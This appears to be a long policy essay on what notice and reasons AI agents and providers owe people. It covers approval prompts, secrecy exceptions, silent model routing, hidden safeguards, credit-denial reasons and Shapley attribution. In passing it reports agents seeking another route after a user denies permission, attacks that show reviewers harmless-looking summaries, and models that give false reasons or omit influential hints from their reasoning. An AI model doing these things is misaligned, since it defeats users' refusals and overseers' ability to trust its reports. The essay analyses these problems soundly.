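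The meaning of this behaviour is disputed. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's research on agent autonomy, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, rising above 40 percent by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes the rise as steadily growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The difference matters because some systems use past approvals to decide what to allow in future, and would treat approvals Ben gave because he was tired as consent.

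*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding from Anthropic's data. Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise a coding agent on one's own screen, but it doesn't protect Ben's landlord, who can't see the screen, or Ben while he is asleep.

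Companies that employ people to approve an agent's work have more options than Ben. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or new training. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the output. Ben can't meet that condition because he wants his chores done.

### Asking only about what nobody can undo

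A better rule would require notice beforehand only for acts that nobody can reverse, and a summary of everything else soon afterward. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a related proposal, that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action and that irreversible actions carry stronger warnings or need extra confirmation.

Such a rule might produce very few prompts. The software company Cosmic reports, again from Anthropic's research, that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about eight of every 1,000 actions. But about half of the tool use in the data was software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. Irreversible actions are probably more common among agents that send emails and make payments. It would still make sense for an agent to tell Ben about a routine email afterwards, because L is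 small even though nobody can unsend it.

A harder problem arises when reversible steps add up to an irreversible result. Ben's agent might move his tax receipts to the bin, which he could undo, and later ask for permission to empty the bin, which sounds routine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. It argues for prompts that state the consequences, so "Empty the bin?" would become "Permanently delete 214 files, including your tax receipts for 2024?"

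A refusal, too, should cover the result and not just the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. If Ben refuses to let his agent empty the bin, the agent may find another command that deletes the files.

An agent can also ask fewer questions by asking the user to approve a plan before it starts work. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully. Some of those rejections may be requests for a better draft, but a plan shows how the steps fit together, so a user has a much better chance of noticing that a clean-up will destroy his receipts. The agent would have to ask again if it departed from the plan in a way that mattered.

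Users could also set rules in advance, such as "never delete anything older than a year without asking". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests rules of this kind with people who have no professional software background. It cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, Ben's rule would require the agent to ask before deleting his old receipts, but the agent could still delete last month's without asking.

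An agent that misunderstood a task may also describe it wrongly in its summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The software around the agent should therefore build the summary from the action log, list acts with approaching deadlines first, and send it while Ben can still cancel the hotel.

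A prompt or a daily summary wouldn't work for Chloe, because she has no account with the delivery company and the agent may process thousands of entries an hour. The company could have the agent propose merges and keep both original entries for, say, 60 days. It would then write to the people whose merged entries conflict, such as by listing two different dates of birth, and make the merge permanent only after giving them time to reply.

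## When notice may be delayed, shortened or withheld

Notice laws have exceptions for cases where a notice would help the wrong person or arrive too late to be useful. The exceptions differ in what they let the sender hide. AI providers need exceptions too, because they sometimes act against their own users by switching them to other models, restricting accounts that seem to belong to children, banning users and occasionally contacting the police.

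### Four exceptions

| Exception | What the person doesn't learn | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | That the bank filed a report | Indefinitely |
| FCRA rule on employee investigations | That an investigation is under way, and who supplied the information | Until the employer acts on it; the sources can stay secret |
| GDPR, Article 23 | Whatever the restricting law covers, sometimes including the restriction itself | As long as the purpose requires |
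| Emergency action | That the act is coming | Until the act, with a prompt hearing afterwards |

The strictest exception covers the reports that banks file about their customers. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g), which OpenJurist reproduces, the Treasury can require a bank to report any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible crime. As PolicyRisk summarises the statute, banks may not tell customers when they file a report. Another clause, which Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* quotes, protects the bank from liability for "any failure to notify the person involved in the transaction". The secrecy is meant to stop a guilty customer from moving the money or destroying records before investigators arrive.

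The ban hides the report but not everything else the bank does. If the bank closes Ana's account, it can tell her so.

An AI agent could easily break this ban by accident. Suppose the bank's agent answers customers' questions and can also read its compliance files. If it tells most customers that there is no report on them, but tells Ana that it can't discuss the matter, she will conclude that there is a report on her. The agent has to give everyone the same refusal, which also lets it avoid lying. Keeping the agent out of those files would be safer still.

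The exception for employers began with a dispute over a 1999 letter in which Federal Trade Commission staff took the view that outside firms that regularly investigate employee misconduct for a fee are consumer reporting agencies. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing explained that the FCRA's rules on consent and advance copies therefore applied to these firms' reports. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the resulting disclosure tipped off wrongdoers, could expose witnesses, and deterred employers from hiring skilled investigators.

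Congress changed the rule in 2003, in what is now section 1681a(y). Employers can use outside experts to investigate suspected misconduct without the employee's advance knowledge or consent, according to FindLaw's *Workplace Misconduct Investigations Now Excluded from the Fair Credit Reporting Act*. An employer that dismisses or suspends her, even partly because of the findings, must give her a summary of their "nature and substance" but can leave out the sources. The law firm Littler notes that the statute doesn't specify how much the summary must contain or exactly when she must get it.

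This exception could probably cover a vendor's AI agent that searches staff emails for expense fraud. An employee would learn that the agent had found duplicate hotel claims, but not which colleague had prompted the search. If the agent found nothing, she might never learn that it had read her email.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets the EU or a member state pass legislation restricting the rights to information for purposes such as public security. According to Wiggin's *European Data Protection Board adopts final version of Guidelines on restrictions*, a restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights, be necessary and proportionate, and remain an exception to the general rule. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, adds that people must be told about the restriction itself unless telling them might prejudice its purpose.

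A company can't create an Article 23 exception in its terms of service, because the article requires legislation. But legislators can write exceptions that help companies. Datenrecht.ch notes that German law excuses private companies from some duties to inform people if disclosure would impair a legal claim and the company's interests outweigh the individual's.

Emergency action withholds the least information from the person affected. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city officials to seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the meat had been sound. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional because it didn't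 assure him a prompt hearing. Officials could also take up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so he might serve the whole suspension before winning.

### Silent switches between models

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sends some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user chose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system may switch to a model designed to take extra care when a conversation touches on sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Each switch applies to a single message. "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked," Turley wrote. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had earlier presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", which would affect far fewer conversations.

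TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that angry paying subscribers couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't particularly clear when a switch happened. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user on OpenAI's forum alleged that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after the system had moved the conversation to GPT-5. The post is undated and may concern an earlier change. If it is accurate, the problem was a false label as well as a missing notice. Withholding notice doesn't require a false statement, just as a bank that can't tell Ana about a report doesn't need to tell her that there isn't one.

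OpenAI had a decent reason to switch models without asking. Someone in crisis may need a careful answer within seconds, and a banner saying that software has judged them distressed could make things worse. But that is a problem with the notice's wording, and a small label with the model's name would embarrass nobody and reveal very little about how the router works. Turley's offer to answer when asked helps only people who already suspect a switch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* sensibly suggests that when a lab can't offer users control, it should offer transparency instead.

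The same issue arose with agents in February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a forum post, describes how a paying user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had become slower and found from the logs that an older model was answering. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, treats such rerouting as part of the safeguards against cyberattacks and lists what a wrongly flagged user can do, including reporting the error and verifying their identity. Those remedies are useful, but the user on the forum had to investigate the slowdown before knowing there was anything to report.

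Switching models without notice matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If a provider moves a user's agent to a weaker model halfway through a long task, the new model may misread the first model's plan, and the user will see only an odd result. The action log should show which model took each step.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises users of ChatGPT and other consumer products "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind the models' behaviour, and further transparency when OpenAI significantly adapts that behaviour. It also instructs the model to say explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction.

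OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the "red-line principles", which include the promise of transparency to consumers, unchanged. He also noted that the instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a default that users can override. That is reasonable for Ben, who may not want to hear about every side effect, but it doesn't protect his landlord.

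These commitments cover only the model, which leaves a large gap. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate layers. The Spec's instructions therefore don't govern a router, an account ban or a referral to the police. Yet the same post argues that AI can't be fair unless people can find out the reasons for their treatment and question it, and this applies equally when a router or a reviewer made the decision. Even for the model, the Spec is partly a target, since GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with it 87 percent of the time in OpenAI's own tests, up from 72 percent for GPT-4o.

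Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is more specific about refusals. Claude may decline without giving reasons, but it should tell users what it won't help with so that they can look elsewhere, even if the business deploying it would prefer otherwise. It shouldn't give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it did its best.

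Five months later, Anthropic adopted a safeguard that does something very similar from outside the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the document Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5. The document describes measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and states that they "will not be visible to the user". The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are visible. Anthropic argued that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing the ban with hidden limits avoids helping those most willing to break it.

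The two documents are compatible in theory, since the constitution covers Claude's choices and the safeguard works regardless of them, but a developer who gets the weaker answer has no reason to care about this distinction.

### Whether secrecy is worth its cost

Providers have a serious argument for hiding some interventions. A visible refusal lets a persistent attacker know that an attempt has failed, and a detailed explanation shows what to change next. If the provider hides the intervention, the attacker may waste days on answers that don't work. Banks keep their reports secret for much the same reason.

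Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, explains that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction applied. Ready reports that Anthropic put the share of affected developers at 0.03 percent. That would be only 300 out of a million developers, but the other 999,700 couldn't find out that they were unaffected.

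Secret restrictions do more harm when the detection system makes mistakes. Consider a hypothetical provider with a million users, one in 1,000 of whom is trying to misuse its model. Its detection system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about eleven in twelve of the people it restricts have done nothing wrong. To avoid alerting the 900, a secret restriction leaves all 9,990 without an appeal. It also deprives the provider of the complaints that would reveal the error rate.

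The comparison with banks is also weaker than it looks. Congress banned banks from telling customers about the report, which goes to the government, and filing it doesn't by itself take anything from the customer. When an AI provider deliberately weakens an answer, the developer loses part of a service it paid for. If the aim is to hinder the development of competing models, the provider also benefits commercially from an exception it wrote itself. Secrecy is probably least effective against the people it is meant for, since a determined rival can compare several models' answers and an ordinary customer usually won't.

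The case for secrecy is stronger where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, as with help towards a biological weapon. But Anthropic made its safeguards against that kind of misuse visible and hid the ones that protect against competitors, which is awkward for its position.

### Disclosing the act but not the method

As a middle position, the provider could disclose that it intervened, the general reason and how to appeal, but keep its detection method secret. The FCRA's rule on investigations already works roughly like this, since the employee gets a summary and the witnesses stay anonymous. The EDPB's guidance also treats telling people about a restriction as the normal case.

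The arrangement works best when the user can prove the disputed fact directly. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT. The system uses signals such as the account's age and usual hours of activity to estimate whether a user is under 18, and restricts content such as graphic violence for those it places under that age. An adult can correct a wrong estimate with a selfie or an identity document, without knowing which signals caused the error. Still, having to give an outside company a picture of one's face to correct someone else's mistake is a real burden. Users can check in their settings whether the restrictions apply to them, but a message when the restrictions begin would be better, because few adults will think to look.

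Proof of identity is less conclusive in cybersecurity because it doesn't show what someone intends, and a verified professional can still misuse a model.

Deciding what reasons to give is hardest for account bans. The user will notice the ban, and OpenAI's terms allow an appeal, but a user told only that they breached a policy has nothing to answer. A novelist whose murder scene looked like a real plan needs to know which conversation led to the ban. Naming the conversation and the policy would give an attacker some information, but much less than revealing the detection criteria. The provider could omit the conversation when it has evidence of an organised campaign, and have a reviewer outside the team that imposed the ban check that claim. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons for many such restrictions.

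If the banned account runs an agent, the provider should follow the emergency model. It may stop Ben's agent at once if someone seems to have hijacked it, but it should tell Ben within minutes and list the unfinished tasks, because his hotel's free cancellation period keeps running while the agent is off. As in *Barchi*, an appeal decided after the harm is done is almost worthless, so the provider should at least let Ben download the action log and finish the tasks himself.

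Reports to the police come closest to the bank's situation. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers may refer a user to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Notifying the user immediately could endanger the victim or the officers, so the provider should be free to hide even the fact that it made a report.

Hiding the report forever is harder to justify. The EDPB guidelines devote a section to how people exercise their rights once a restriction ends, and US courts can order a provider to keep a warrant secret from a user for a period the court considers appropriate. A rule for AI providers could require notice after, say, 90 days unless a court extends the delay. If officers visit the novelist, he will learn of the report anyway. But if they read it, decide he was writing fiction and file it under his name, he would learn of the record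 only from a delayed notice.

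## What reasons the notice must give

When no exception applies, Ana's bank has to tell her why it refused the car loan, or how to find out. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, meaning the few main factors behind the refusal. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds these rules:

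- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- No fixed number applies, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender must give the real reason even when its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as with "age of automobile".
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

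The commentary's advice to give no more than four reasons can conflict with the ban on leaving out any principal reason. If six factors weighed about equally against Ana, the bank must either list all six or decide that two were not principal. Regulation B doesn't define "principal", so the bank has some discretion.

The permitted reasons also depend on how the lender decided. If a scoring system refused the applicant, the reasons must be factors in that system. If an employee decided, the reasons must be factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. If an employee refused the applicant after the file was referred for a borderline score, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

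A lender that uses the sample letter's checklist of 23 reasons must still follow these rules. According to the notes on the CFPB's forms, a lender doesn't comply if its real reason isn't on the list and it ticks the closest item instead. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The FCRA separately requires the lender to list the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, but that list can't replace the reasons for the decision. The factors explain the score, which may be only one part of the decision.

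### Two lawful lists from one scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several factors and adds them up. The commentary offers lenders two methods for choosing reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

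Suppose Ana's bank uses a scorecard with five factors and a pass mark of 200, and she scores 180. The numbers are invented.

| Factor | Ana's points | Average near the pass mark | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 78 | 23 |
| Share of credit limits used | 30 | 42 | 12 | 44 | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 26 | 36 | 10 | 37 | 11 |
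| Recent credit applications | 31 | 32 | 1 | 47 | 16 |
| Time in current job | 38 | 32 | −6 | 34 | −4 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 22 | 240 | 60 |

If the bank gives two reasons and compares Ana with people near the pass mark, it will list her use of credit limits and the length of her credit history. If it compares her with all applicants, it will list her payment history and her recent credit applications. The two lists don't overlap, even though her file, the scorecard and the decision are the same. People who barely pass tend to have a few late payments, so Ana's late payments stand out only in the comparison with all applicants.

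If the notice listed four reasons, both methods would select the same four factors in a different order. But many scorecards have more than five factors, so listing more reasons doesn't always solve the problem.

If the credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, only the comparison with all applicants points Ana to the error. If her file is correct and she wants a loan soon, the comparison with near-passers is more useful, because she can do more about her card balances than about old late payments. Even then, improving her use of credit to the near-pass average would give her only 192 points, and she wouldn't learn from the letter that she would still fail.

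### Two circulars and their withdrawal

Lenders increasingly use machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past borrowers' data and can combine many more inputs than a scorecard. The CFPB issued two policy statements about them. Circular 2022-03 (May 2022) took the position that a lender still owes specific reasons even if it doesn't understand its model well enough to give them. A footnote warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

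The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their profession, the lender probably can't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. If the lender closes an account because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should name details such as the type of shop or goods. The circular cites a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that the lender CompuCredit reduced credit lines partly because customers spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

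Lenders' trade groups complained that the bureau was using circulars to create duties without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Another objection was that the commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining it, and "purchasing history" looks as much like a named factor as "length of residence" does. Bureau staff had themselves stressed the rule's flexibility in a 2020 article on AI models.

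The argument about substance is fairly weak. A model that penalises spending at pawn shops is scoring that spending, not purchases in general, and the example about bank references already requires lenders to name the narrower factor. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), long before either circular, a federal appeals court held that "credit references are insufficient" was not specific enough. The procedural complaint is stronger against the circular's detailed examples than against its main point, which largely restates the commentary.

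The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, counted 67 guidance documents in the withdrawal. The bureau wrote in its Federal Register (2025) notice that it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also planned to enforce less. The bureau objected that much of the earlier guidance went beyond the statutes, but it identified no error in either circular and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

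The circulars never bound lenders, so their withdrawal didn't change what lenders owe applicants. The rules on specific, accurate and principal reasons remain in Regulation B and its commentary. An amendment that took effect in July 2026, described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), left these rules in place but removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. An applicant who relies on Regulation B now has to show that the lender treated her differently because of a protected characteristic, so the lender's true reasons matter more as evidence. The circulars' withdrawal does affect enforcement, since applicants can depend less on the CFPB and more on state attorneys general, other federal agencies and their own lawsuits.

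### Dividing a refusal among interacting factors

A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so anyone can see how many points an applicant lost on each one. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. High card balances might add a little risk for someone with a long credit history and a lot for someone with a short one. The lender then has to decide how much of the combined effect to attribute to each factor.

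A team at the bank Wells Fargo proposed an answer. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. The bank picks a reference applicant whom it would approve. It then changes the reference applicant's values into Ana's, one factor at a time, and records how much each change moves the model's output. The result depends on the order of the changes, so the bank averages over all possible orders. For factor k among n factors, the contribution is

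φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

S is a group of factors, other than k, that the bank has already changed to Ana's values, and |S| is its size. f(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have Ana's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group.

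With two factors there are only two orders, and each counts for half. Suppose the model gives these invented risk figures:

| Card balances | Credit history | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 10 |
| Ana's | Reference | 14 |
| Reference | Ana's | 12 |
| Ana's | Ana's | 24 |

If the bank changes the balances first, that adds 4, and changing the credit history then adds 10. If it changes the history first, that adds 2, and changing the balances then adds 12. The balances' contribution is the average of 4 and 12, which is 8, and the history's contribution is the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. Together they account for the whole difference of 14 between Ana and the reference applicant. On their own, the two factors would have added 4 and 2, and the method divides the remaining 8 equally between them.

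Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network that predicted defaults from ten factors. One applicant had an 86 percent predicted risk of default, against a cut-off of 25 percent. Three of the four largest contributions came from overlapping measures of overdue accounts, so a letter with four reasons would have given nearly the same reason three times. When the team treated the overlapping measures as one factor, that factor accounted for 76 percent of the difference and the age of the applicant's oldest credit account for 30 percent. These figures exceed 100 percent because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. How a lender groups its factors therefore affects which other reasons fit in the letter.

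The calculation requires the model's output for every combination of values. Ten factors require 1,024 outputs and twenty require about a million, roughly the most the team considered practical. For larger models, the team recommends merging related factors.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A faithful explanation accurately reflects what produced the decision. Researchers have many tests of faithfulness, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

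A hypothetical bank uses a model that refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or no income. The bank refuses an applicant with both problems but tells him only about the bankruptcy. A test called sufficiency keeps only the named factor and checks whether the model still refuses. It does, so the explanation passes. A test called comprehensiveness removes the named factor and checks whether the refusal disappears. It doesn't, because he still has no income, so the explanation fails.

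*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines eight such tests. The tests differ in which altered inputs they try, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none is simply the correct one, because an explanation like "bankruptcy" could mean either that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal or that the applicant would have got the loan without it. Which claim matters depends on the explanation's purpose.

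Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a refusal letter gives good grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval line when using the Wells Fargo method. The letter is meant to explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how she fell short of the standard, not how she differs from an ideal customer. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their worked example used a much stronger applicant, with a default risk of 1.6 percent. Shanklin and colleagues also cite the commentary's comparison with people near the pass mark, but this support is limited because the commentary equally permits comparison with all applicants.

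The letter's purpose doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit together raise a measure of default risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each interacting factor, so a letter with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting the use of credit alone would lower the measure by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the high use of credit was an error in the applicant's file, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

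Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this case but fail in others. For the applicant with a bankruptcy and no income, correcting either problem alone changes nothing, so neither would appear in his letter. A lender could calculate both rankings and list the top factors from each. The letter would be slightly longer but less likely to omit the entry the applicant most needs to check.

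### What a short list takes for granted

Even an accurate list can mislead the person who reads it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, studied lists of reasons along with counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have produced a different result. They identify four assumptions behind both:

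- Changing a factor corresponds to a clear action. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment, and might be refused again.
- The data alone can show which differences are large. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two could give the same person different reasons.
- The factor matters only for this decision. An applicant may have good reasons to change jobs, such as better health insurance, that matter more to her than the loan.
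- The model stays the same, treats more of a good thing as better, and only approves or refuses. In practice lenders retrain their models, a model might prefer three years in a job to six, and a lender also sets the interest rate.

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should build models in which, for example, an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk. But lenders can't know each applicant's other plans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting enough information to learn them would invade applicants' privacy.

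They also worry about the power lenders gain from choosing which explanation to give. A bank could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, which earns it more, and never mention what a cheaper loan would require. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they choose their explanations. The scorecard example supports this, since Ana can't properly interpret "length of credit history" unless the bank tells her whom it compared her with, which would take one sentence.

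Barocas and colleagues distinguish between justifying a decision and giving advice. A list of principal reasons shows which factors counted most against someone, even those she can't change. A counterfactual explanation usually gives the easiest change that would have led to a different decision, so it can hide that the decision depended mainly on something like race. If the main purpose of a notice is to expose discrimination, a list of principal reasons is safer.

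### Explanations on request in Europe

European law puts more weight on explaining how the system reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. She asked the agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Article 15 of the GDPR.

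The EU's Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

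For Ana, an explanation of that kind might read: "With card balances $2,000 lower, you would have got the loan." This is more useful than "share of credit limits used" because it gives the direction and size of the change. But it describes only one way she could have been approved, and may not reveal what counted most against her. A single example of a changed input also seems to explain little about the principles a system applied, unless the agency adds which kinds of data it used and roughly how much each mattered.

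The agency had argued that its trade secrets limited what it could disclose. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. US credit law largely avoids this dispute, because a letter that names four factors reveals almost nothing about how the model weighs them. Barocas and colleagues warn that a company that gives out enough changed-input explanations may eventually reveal its model, so the European approach needs an authority or court to decide what the company must disclose.

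### Reasons an agency can't replace later

Administrative law also requires that the reasons exist when the decision is made. Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to state briefly their grounds for a denial, unless they are affirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), a company that wanted to contest a seizure of cash asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to waive the required bond because it couldn't afford one. The agency replied that the company's claim was "not adequately supported". A federal appeals court held that this was a conclusion, not an explanation, but upheld the denial because internal memos from the time of the decision contained the agency's reasoning.

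The memos' date mattered because of *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. It relied on what it took to be the courts' established rules on the duties of company managers. The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't forbid the purchases. The commission also defended its order by citing its own experience with such reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider a reason that the order had not relied on, and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result based on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

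The agency may therefore reach the same outcome, but the rule makes it decide again on grounds it is prepared to state, instead of letting its lawyers find better ones. ECOA has no equivalent rule. If a bank offers a new reason in court, it may show that its letter was inaccurate, and an applicant who alleges discrimination can use the change as evidence that the bank is hiding its real reason. But no court will reverse an otherwise lawful refusal because the bank changed its explanation.

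A bank that calculates Shapley contributions also does so after the model has decided. This is acceptable under *Chenery*'s logic if the bank uses the same version of the model and the same data, because it is then examining the original decision. If the bank has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version, it can explain only what the new model would do.

### An agent has no fixed list of factors

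A scorecard has a fixed list of factors and one output. The AI agent that handled Ana's application worked from the bank's instructions, her application, a consumer report, several months of account statements, the result of an income-checking tool and whatever web pages it opened. Suppose one page reported that her employer was planning layoffs, and the bank's instructions included an instruction to be cautious about unstable incomes. The agent refused the loan but would have approved it if either the page or that instruction had been missing.

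The closest item on the sample checklist is "temporary or irregular employment", but that would be false because Ana has a permanent job. An accurate reason would be "news report of planned layoffs at your employer". The bank can write that beside "other", but only if it knows that the report was the reason for its decision.

The usual methods don't help the bank find the reasons for the agent's decision. The bank has no average score for a web page, so neither of the commentary's comparisons works. The Shapley method needs a reference value for every input, and it is unclear what the reference version of a news report would be. Changing one factor in a scorecard leaves the others as they were, but an agent's early results determine what it reads next. If the bank deleted the page and ran the agent again, the agent might find the same news elsewhere. If the agent read 300 separate items,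 the full Shapley calculation would need about 10⁹⁰ outputs. The bank could reduce that number by grouping the items by document or testing a sample of combinations, but it would have to choose the groups, and that choice can change the reasons.

The commentary has no category for such an agent. Its rules cover factors a system scored or a person reviewed, but the agent gave no scores and isn't a person. The closest fit is probably the rule for human decisions, under which the reasons must come from what the employee actually reviewed. The action log can show which documents the agent opened, but not which of them changed the result.

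For lending, the bank can avoid much of the difficulty by having the agent collect facts and enter them in fixed fields, then using a scorecard to decide, so the reasons come from a known list. If the agent misread an account statement, though, the letter would list "income insufficient", which is the correct factor but rests on a wrong income figure. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to print the figure, but a line such as "monthly income used: $1,900" would let Ana see the mistake immediately.

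Dividing the work this way is impractical for tasks that nobody can reduce to a form. Ben's agent cancelled a subscription after looking through his email, calendar and bank statements, and no scorecard exists for that decision. If Ben asked why, the agent would almost certainly give a fluent answer, but he would still need to know, as the Court did in *Chenery*, whether the answer gave the original grounds or ones composed afterwards.

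## Whether an AI agent can report its own reasons and actions truthfully

If Ben's agent writes its own report, it might say it cancelled the subscription for a reason that had no effect on its decision. It might also claim to have cancelled a subscription that is still running. The software around the agent can catch that false claim because it has a record of the website's reply, but a false reason is much harder to catch.

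### Planting a hint to see if the model mentions it

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A notice could draw its reasons from this text, called the chain of thought, but researchers can judge whether the text is complete only if they already know what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic created a known influence by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

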